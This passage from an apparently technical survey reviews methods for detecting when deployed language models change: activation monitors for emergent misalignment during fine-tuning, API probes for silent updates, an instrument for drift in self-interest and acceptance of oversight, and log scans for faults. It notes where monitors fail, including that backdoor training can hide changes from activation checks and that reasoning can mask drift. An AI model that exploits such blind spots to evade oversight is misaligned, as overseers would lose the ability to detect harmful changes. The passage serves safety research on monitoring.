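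Someone who wants to hide a change can also train the model so that its activations on ordinary text show little trace of it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. When they penalised the model during training for departing from the original on ordinary prompts, comparing activations on ordinary text no longer worked well. A scan of an activation log would have the same weakness until someone used the trigger.

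Both studies compare a model before and after training, so they do not show when the change happened. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They counted a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

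On training data it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the 6% line. The alarm came early in four runs and late in the other four. This locates the change in time, measured in training steps. The method is a per-step monitor because it judges each checkpoint without using earlier ones.

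The monitor reads activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, so an unchanged model given the same prompts should produce nearly the same readings every time. Detecting a change is therefore easy, and the hard part is telling harmful changes from harmless ones. In a test that paired dangerous advice about extreme sports with harmless advice, training on the harmless advice moved two models' activations about 70% as far as training on the dangerous advice did. A monitor that used only the total distance moved missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints in the main experiment.

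The monitor also needs recalibration for new settings. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Almost all of the drift in activations happened within the first ten steps of this training, so checkpoints every ten steps were too far apart to show when it began.

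Other studies track activations during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measures them on a fixed test set after every 400 training examples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed dictionary of features to track which features reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) correlates the activations of every pair of checkpoints from a model's original training and plots the results to find when its representations shifted. None of these studies scans a deployment log to find when a change starts and ends.

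Such a scan could find changes that don't show in the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used Nghiem and colleagues' code on a reasoning model fine-tuned with different shares of harmful medical advice. The internal readings moved steadily as the share rose, but the answers barely changed until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share rose. At the lower shares, a scan of the answers it gave with reasoning on would probably have found nothing, however well the operator chose the windows.

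## Detecting fine-tuning and silent model updates

Customers can rarely read a model's activations or search its provider's logs, but they can send it the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. Several research groups have built monitors for silent updates this way. Because the prompts are fixed, shifts in user requests can't be mistaken for changes in the model, as they can in a scan of an ordinary log. However, these monitors miss changes that affect only other kinds of request.

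### Auditing one behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a model still behaves like an earlier version of itself. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores the two answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test is a betting game like the ones behind e-detectors. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the scores so far, bets on how the next two will differ. If the old version scores $b$ and the new one $b'$, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

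$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets the auditor ignore small differences. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value. If the versions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters to undo their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

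Fine-tuning Llama on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety also increased its toxicity, in all five sets of tasks tried. The model trained on a mix that included describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected all five models when the tolerance was set to 0.0038, the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause.

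The tolerance makes the test less suitable for live monitoring. The test divides its wealth by $e^{\varepsilon}$ at every prompt, so if the network's bets gain nothing over 1,000 prompts, a tolerance of 0.0038 reduces the wealth to about 2% of its starting value. To detect a change that began then, the test would have to multiply its wealth by about 900 instead of 20. CUSUM and e-detectors avoid this problem by restarting repeatedly as data arrive. Richter and colleagues also note that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

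### The log probabilities of one token

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens (word fragments) along with the output text. These numbers carry far more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one output token, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

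The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's. The method therefore averages repeated requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the two samples, and $k$ tokens appear in total, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a_i'\right|$$

Shuffling the requests between the two samples gives a p-value.

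To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Log probabilities from ten requests to each version distinguished altered models from originals with an average AUC of 0.915. A quiz of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and an earlier method that compared whole answers reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the quiz and $146 with the earlier method.

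The method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (individual providers' copies of models) every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed or denied them. Without confirmed cases, the researchers could not measure the false-alarm rate, so they chose a very strict rule.

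This live monitor resembles a scan with one fixed window length. Because its baseline moves, it is poorly suited to detecting gradual change. If a model drifted steadily for 30 days, two adjacent one-day windows would differ by only a thirtieth of the total change. The researchers suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a successor method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

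Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, determines how much a near-tie matters. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by $g$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. Suppose an update shifts an exact tie by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50% to 50.5%, which would take tens of thousands of requests to notice. At 0.01 it moves from 50% to 88%. For a prompt with a clear favourite, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same token before and after a small update. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small update grows without limit at a tie and falls to zero everywhere else.

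To find border inputs, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. Exact ties for the most likely token should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and server noise make them common in practice. The monitor found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how extensive the search was.

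In tests on nine open models, sending each of five border inputs three times detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only output text had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method had an AUC of 0.87.

The paper's simplest alarm rule reports a change whenever a token appears in one sample but not in the other. This rule needs more than three requests per prompt. With two tied tokens, three requests to an unchanged model all return the same token a quarter of the time, and there is a 76% chance that this happens for at least one of five prompts. Six requests to a single prompt would lower the false-alarm probability to about 3% per check.

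The experiments instead use the distance between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the prompts. When the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, they counted a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern, but the rule misses temporary changes that last less than four days.

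Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes this way. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that the monitoring continues and that providers should disclose even small changes so that customers can check their own uses.

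### Fingerprints of whole answers

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that compares the meaning of short answers. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests of a few tokens each, spread over a fixed set of prompts. The system turns the answers into embeddings and measures the energy distance between the old and new answers to each prompt. Energy distance is closely related to MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. The system sums these distances across prompts and runs a shuffling test on the sum to get a p-value. It then uses e-values to combine the p-values from successive fingerprints, so it can monitor an endpoint over time.

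In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the system detected a different model family, a newer version, different server software and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) at the first opportunity. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. A per-step monitor with a strict threshold could easily have missed it.

Because the baseline stays fixed until an alarm, a slow drift should become easier to detect as it grows, unlike in the live log-probability monitor. However, every comparison uses the same first fingerprint, so if that one happens to be unusual, all the later p-values will tend to be too low. Leshin and colleagues saw no false alarms in their controlled tests but did not measure how often they occur in longer use.

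On live endpoints, one alarm coincided with a hardware switch that the provider, Parasail, later confirmed. Another provider, DeepInfra, had a Kimi K2 endpoint that set off an alarm at nearly every fingerprint in November 2025. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, set off none. If DeepInfra was constantly routing requests to different hardware, the alarms were correct, but they would not help much in finding a particular update.

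### An update partway through the sample

Most of these tests compare a sample taken before an update with one taken after it. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) also considered an update that arrives while the sample is being collected. They used 22,000 short texts per sample from two older OpenAI models and scored each text by how improbable it was under GPT-2. They compared the two distributions of scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

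The gap between the two models was 0.365. When one sample contained four percentage points more of the new model's text than the other, the gap between the samples was about 0.015, just large enough for the test to detect at the 5% level. The test did not detect a difference of one percentage point.

The test needed 880 texts from the new model, four percent of the 22,000, because it ignored the order of the texts and so diluted the new model's among all the others. If the new model's texts were consecutive, a scan could compare them with the rest directly. By the standard approximation for this test, the scan would nearly always detect a run of about 150, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 242 million windows. This assumes that the texts are independent and that reviews, news stories and tweets are mixed at random.

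### Measuring drift at known doses

These monitors detect that something has changed, but the user also needs to know whether the model has become more harmful. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) treats this as a measurement problem. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

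The instrument has three sets of questions. The first tests self-interest, meaning whether the model takes options that give it more resources or access than its task requires. The second tests whether it accepts human oversight. These two sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings. The third has 35 harmful requests. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and the result is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

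To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference for each was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This controls for changes in behaviour that fine-tuning on harmless data can itself cause. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers alone.

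Kaplan checked for false alarms by having every model answer every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so any significant difference was a false alarm. At the 5% level, there were false alarms in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. But readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers, so a hardware change could look like a small drift.

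The instrument's stated resolution is the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The labelling model contributed at most 16% of the noise in the comparisons Kaplan analysed, so a better labelling model would hardly help. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

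The rates other studies report are often too low for such tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.

A preliminary run showed how a single overall score can hide a change. It measured seven dimensions of Qwen's behaviour before and after fully harmful training. The overall rate of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. If the seven dimensions had equal weight, two falls of that size would lower the average by only about five points, also within the noise.

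Testing the dimensions separately requires a correction for seven tests, but that raises the threshold only from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors. Kaplan also wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had moved, which avoided the problem of choosing a score after seeing the data. On the new questions, the self-interest drift was 12 points instead of 18. Shrinkage like this is expected when a result is picked out for being large.

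### How reasoning masks drift

The main experiments measured self-interest at each dose. The table gives the change in aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
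| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The instrument detected drift at doses of 50% and above with reasoning off, but only at 90% and above with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the fall at the 25% dose was too small for it to detect. At the 75% dose, the measurement with reasoning on was precise enough to rule out a drift of more than three points in the answers, yet the same weights showed a drift of 30 points with reasoning off.

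A short stretch of reasoning is enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though most of the reasoning passages were cut off before they finished. Meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide part of the drift, but that result is less certain.

Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model did not appear to be planning misaligned answers and then covering them up. A monitor that scored the reasoning text would therefore probably have missed the drift as well. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again.

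The reasoning setting is as important to log as the type of request. Even the model trained on correct advice gave aligned answers 97% of the time with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and 84% with none. If an operator switched reasoning off, a scan would correctly find a sudden drop that day, even though the weights had not changed. If the model had also had harmful fine-tuning months earlier, the drop would be larger, and anyone relying on its date would miss the fine-tuning as a cause.

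### Comparing the two sides of each checkpoint

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to a divergence scan on a language model. Arnold and colleagues look for sudden changes during training, using a method from physics for finding phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. They treat each point between two neighbouring checkpoints as a possible transition and compare the model's outputs on either side.

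The method first averages the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before the point to get $P_{\text{left}}$, and those of the $L$ checkpoints after it to get $P_{\text{right}}$. The researchers tried several divergences, including Jensen-Shannon, and mostly used one that can be written as

$$D = \frac12\sum_x\frac{\left(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

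where the sum runs over all possible output texts $x$. It is 0 if the two sides are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. Nobody can list every possible text, so the researchers generate a sample at each checkpoint and use the models' own probabilities for those texts to estimate $D$. A peak in $D$ marks a likely transition.

They also tested the method on a prompt with a known change point, asking models whether a number was larger than 42 and varying the number. $D$ peaked around 42 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model, as it should for a model that can compare numbers, but stayed flat for the versions without instruction tuning.

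The segment length $L$ determines which changes show up. When differences are small, $D$ grows with the square of the difference between the two segment averages. One odd checkpoint makes up only $1/L$ of its segment, so its contribution to $D$ shrinks by a factor of $L^2$. In a steady drift, the centres of the two segments are $L$ checkpoints apart, so $D$ grows by a factor of $L^2$. Going from $L=1$ to $L=6$ therefore divides the $D$ from an isolated outlier by 36 and multiplies the $D$ from a steady drift by 36. A lasting jump gives about the same peak $D$ at either length.

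The results on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, fit this pattern. With $L=1$ and very short prompts, $D$ peaked near training steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the outputs changed sharply for a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what they had been. With $L=6$, $D$ peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000, around the time the weights in one layer were changing quickly. Some peaks depended on the prompt, which suggests the model learned different behaviours at different times.

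The method has two drawbacks for finding behaviour changes in a log. Drift at a constant rate raises $D$ equally everywhere, so it produces no peak, however large $L$ is. Arnold and colleagues also set no threshold to control false alarms over all the candidate points. A full scan would also try many segment lengths and let both ends of a window move. Ordinary logs seldom contain the probabilities used in the formula, but the researchers suggest estimating the divergence with a classifier trained to tell the two sides apart.

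### A shift caused by answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how easily researchers can misread a real shift. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. After the first round, the model gave misaligned answers to some unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples seemed to fix this, and the second round of risky advice did not bring the problem back. It looked as if a small amount of good data could make a model safe and keep it safe.

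However, the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the recovered model misaligned again. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came from the length of the training answers rather than their good advice.

The evaluation used only eight questions with 50 answers each, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a more precise monitor would not have prevented the mistake, because the model's behaviour had changed and the error was in explaining why. The remedy is to compare training sets that differ only in the property of interest. Kaplan did this with financial advice by matching the safe answers to the risky ones in length and tone. In a deployment log, an operator can at least scan answer length as a separate score and check whether it changed at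 the same time as the behaviour.

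## Finding changes inside conversations and deployment logs

The monitors for silent updates compare separate samples of answers to fixed prompts. An operator with only a running log has to find the change inside that log, often without an earlier sample as a baseline. Two 2026 studies tested monitors under these conditions, one on long conversations and the other on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in steps.

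### Long conversations

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol tested whether monitors can detect when a model is losing track of a long task. Each dialogue had 100 turns. A typical turn reported a delivery to a warehouse and asked how much stock the warehouse now held, so every answer could be marked right or wrong. Şenol ran 30 dialogues with each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

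In 18 of the 30 conversations, the questions changed in difficulty at set turns. They got harder in two steps at turns 34 and 68, got harder in one step at turn 51, or were harder from turn 34 to turn 66 and then became easy again. The other 12 kept one difficulty throughout and served as the unchanged streams for setting thresholds.

The study scored each answer in six ways. Accuracy, robustness to rewording and efficiency all require the correct answer, which a deployed system seldom has. The other three do not:

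- Consistency is how often repeated samples give the same answer.
- Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the reasoning.
- Stability is how similar the reasoning is across repeated samples.

Five running detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, monitored these scores as averages over the latest 20 turns.

Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The other scores reflected little of this decline. For GPT-4o-mini, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the dialogue, and coherence fell by only 0.07, to 0.47. Consistency fell more, from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped. A model with the wrong stock count can still reason coherently from it and give the same wrong answer every time.

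Şenol also replayed an earlier experiment on 48 maths problems, in which the details of each problem arrived over several turns. Keeping the model's own earlier replies in the context had cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%. The replay joined finished sessions into one stream that switched from sessions without those replies to sessions with them. Şenol set the thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams, at a family-wise error rate of 5%, and checked them on another 2,000. The highest detection rate of any configuration was 6.7%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

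### A decline that starts at the first turn

Şenol blames much of the failure in the long dialogues on the lack of a normal period. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, before any detector had a baseline, and it also fell in the 12 dialogues meant to show normal behaviour. For most configurations that monitored accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors on the other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

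A scan that takes its baseline from the same dialogue has this problem too. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy implies about 14 correct answers in 100 turns, seven of them in the first 20. If the turns were independent, those 20 turns would score about 3.5 for unusually high accuracy in Kulldorff's version of the scan. But two correct answers in a row score 4.1, and 88% of shuffled copies would contain such a pair, so the scan would probably find nothing. Adding up the evidence from all 30 dialogues, turn by turn, would raise the score to about 100. The scan would then find the boundary but report the good early turns as the anomaly.

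The collapse is obvious when measured against an outside baseline. In a second set of runs, an exact summary of the current state replaced the conversation history, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65%. With 65% as the forecast, the same turns of a single dialogue with full history would have a scan score of about 55. Dependence between turns would reduce this score, since one wrong count can spoil many later answers, but the margin is very large. A running monitor with this baseline would also detect the collapse easily.

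### Scheduled changes and short streams

The runs with state summaries had no background collapse, so they were a fairer test of whether monitors could detect the scheduled changes. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. CUSUM on average accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 Llama dialogues and 1 of 18 Gemma dialogues. A threshold on coherence detected it in 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues with no scheduled change.

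The monitor's design was partly responsible, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes began at turn 34. A later version compared each turn with turns 1 to 30 and detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model when it monitored accuracy. Its threshold was set on GPT-4o-mini, where it caused no false alarms, but it caused false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama dialogues. When the monitor tracked coherence instead, it detected only 5 to 8 of the changes.

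A single dialogue also contains too little data. Suppose accuracy is normally $p_0$ and falls to $p_1$. A check on the average of $N$ independent answers, with false-alarm probability $\alpha$, has power $\beta$ only if the drop is at least

$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\sigma_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal score falls with probability $q$. The table gives the smallest drop from 80% accuracy, in percentage points, that Şenol calculated or simulated for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm target. Each average covers 20 turns from every dialogue in the pool.

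| Dialogues pooled | One check, calculated | 67 checks, calculated | Actual detectors, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 38 | about 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 18 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The scheduled changes were hard to detect because they lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points, and a plain scan would not have solved this problem. A fall from 80% to 60% over the 33 hard turns has a signal strength of 2.9, but a plain scan of 100 normally distributed scores needs a threshold of at least 3.3 just to control false alarms from single steps. Pooling six dialogues would raise the strength to 7.0, enough for a scan or a well-tuned CUSUM to detect the change.

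When Şenol pooled real dialogues in groups of six, CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. It also raised an alarm on one of the four unchanged pools, but four pools are too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

### Agents that fail partway through a task

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) monitored agents for failures such as repeating the same action or losing sight of the goal. The data cover 2,823 runs with three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the failed runs, Dubey had introduced the fault at a known step.

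The monitor groups its scores into three channels: an embedding of the step's output, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool used and the time taken. In each channel, a small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and a separate CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals crosses a threshold set on other healthy runs.

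Detection varied a great deal between types of failure and between datasets.

| Failure | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

Dubey also compared this running monitor with a per-step monitor that measured each step's distance from normal. Of 1,002 introduced failures, the running monitor detected 645 and the per-step monitor 429. The running monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps left, and 40 points higher with nine or more. This is direct evidence from language models that accumulating information across steps helps when a change lasts. In a set of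 771 failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the running monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures.

The monitor's false-alarm rate often exceeded the 5% target. In one comparison, the monitor detected 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. Simple rules, such as recalculating a total from the tool results, caught 60% of the same failures and flagged none of the healthy runs. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and separated failures from healthy runs little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. Recalibrating the monitor on the Llama model raised the AUC to 0.885.

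No monitor based on surprise detected slow goal drift, probably because each prediction is based on the agent's recent steps and so shifts with the drift. A scan of the same surprise scores would have no more information than CUSUM had. The operator would need a score that compares each step with a fixed reference, such as the original task. Dubey found that only a measure of the run's consistency with itself detected slow drift, and only weakly.

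### Faults that affect a small share of traffic

Many faults in deployed models affect only some requests. In one case, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates this fault from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and says that it got worse from August 29. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the affected share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then increased the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. The peak lasted one hour, according to InfoQ. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

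The affected share can be even smaller. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a bug that made its coding model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

These shares make it possible to calculate how many answers a scan would need, although neither company has published the scores that the calculation requires. Suppose a judge flags 2% of normal answers as faulty and a share $p_1$ of the answers that the bug affects. If the bug affects a fraction $f$ of answers, the flag rate in the window is

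$$p_W = 0.02 + f\,(p_1-0.02)$$

In Chan and Walther's simulations, a size-adjusted scan detected 97% of changes with a signal strength of 5. For flags, that strength corresponds to a log likelihood ratio of $5^2/2 = 12.5$, so the window must contain about $12.5/D(p_W\,\|\,0.02)$ answers, where $D$ is the KL divergence. The table gives the results, which are roughest for the shortest windows.

| Share of answers affected | Judge flags 4% of affected answers | Judge flags 10% | Judge flags 50% |
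|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,600 | 150 | 10 |
| 16% | 50,000 | 3,600 | 160 |
| 0.8% | 19 million | 1.2 million | 35,000 |
| 0.25% | 200 million | 12 million | 350,000 |

When the share of affected answers is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect a bug. At 0.8%, detecting a bug that only doubled the flag rate of affected answers would take 19 million answers, or about 800,000 a day from August 5 to August 28. A customer with 10,000 answers from that period would have about 80 affected ones. Even if the judge flagged half of those, the excess would be only 2.7 standard deviations.

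With that much data, the operator would also detect many changes that have nothing to do with the model. In the 19-million-answer case, the flag rate rises from 2% to 2.016%. At the refusal rates in the earlier example, an increase in security questions from 10% to 10.16% of traffic would cause the same rise. No operator could hold the mix of requests that steady for weeks, and few could forecast the normal rate that precisely.

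A scan needs fewer answers when the score is more specific. For the language-switching bug, the operator could flag answers that change language unexpectedly. If this happened in one in 10,000 normal answers and in half of the affected ones, a scan would need about 5,500 answers, compared with 350,000 for the general judge. The true number would be higher, because this estimate treats each session as one answer and uses the full 0.25%.

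Dividing the log into groups can also help. Xie suggests the error rates of particular subgroups as one possible score to monitor. If the operator had scanned each server group separately and the misrouted requests had filled one group's log, about 1,600 answers from that group would have been enough to detect the change even in the hardest case. At 0.8% of traffic, those answers would have arrived within about 200,000 requests instead of 19 million. Correcting for the number of groups would reduce this gain somewhat.

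Because the affected share rose, a scan could give the wrong start date for the fault. If traffic was steady and the share averaged more than about 2.5% over the final week, the best flat window would start around August 29. An investigator would then find the traffic change that made the fault worse, but might miss the bug that began on August 5.

Logs can still contain faults that fixed tests do not trigger. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Fresh test prompts would never have triggered this bug. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm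 the cause. A scan that treated resumed sessions as a separate group could have looked for the fault without other sessions diluting its effect, but only if someone had thought to group them that way.

### No direct comparison on language-model logs

None of these studies tested an all-windows scan against both per-step and running monitors on language-model logs. Şenol tested running detectors and a threshold rule, and Dubey compared running with per-step monitors. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with e-detectors included only running monitors. Xie argues for monitoring deployed models with change-point methods but reports no experiments. The case for scanning such logs is therefore still based on theory, simulations and results from other fields.

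Dubey has published the agent runs, including the step at which each introduced fault began, so other researchers could run a scan on the same data. But most of these runs are short, and the failures usually last until the end, which favours running monitors over scans. Şenol's dialogues include a temporary change, the hard stretch from turn 34 to 66, but only six dialogues per model have it. A better test would use a provider's logs from a fault with known dates and a known share of affected traffic, such as the Sonnet 4 routing bug. The test would give every method the same baseline and false-alarm rate, then check whether each detected the fault and how closely it recovered the dates.
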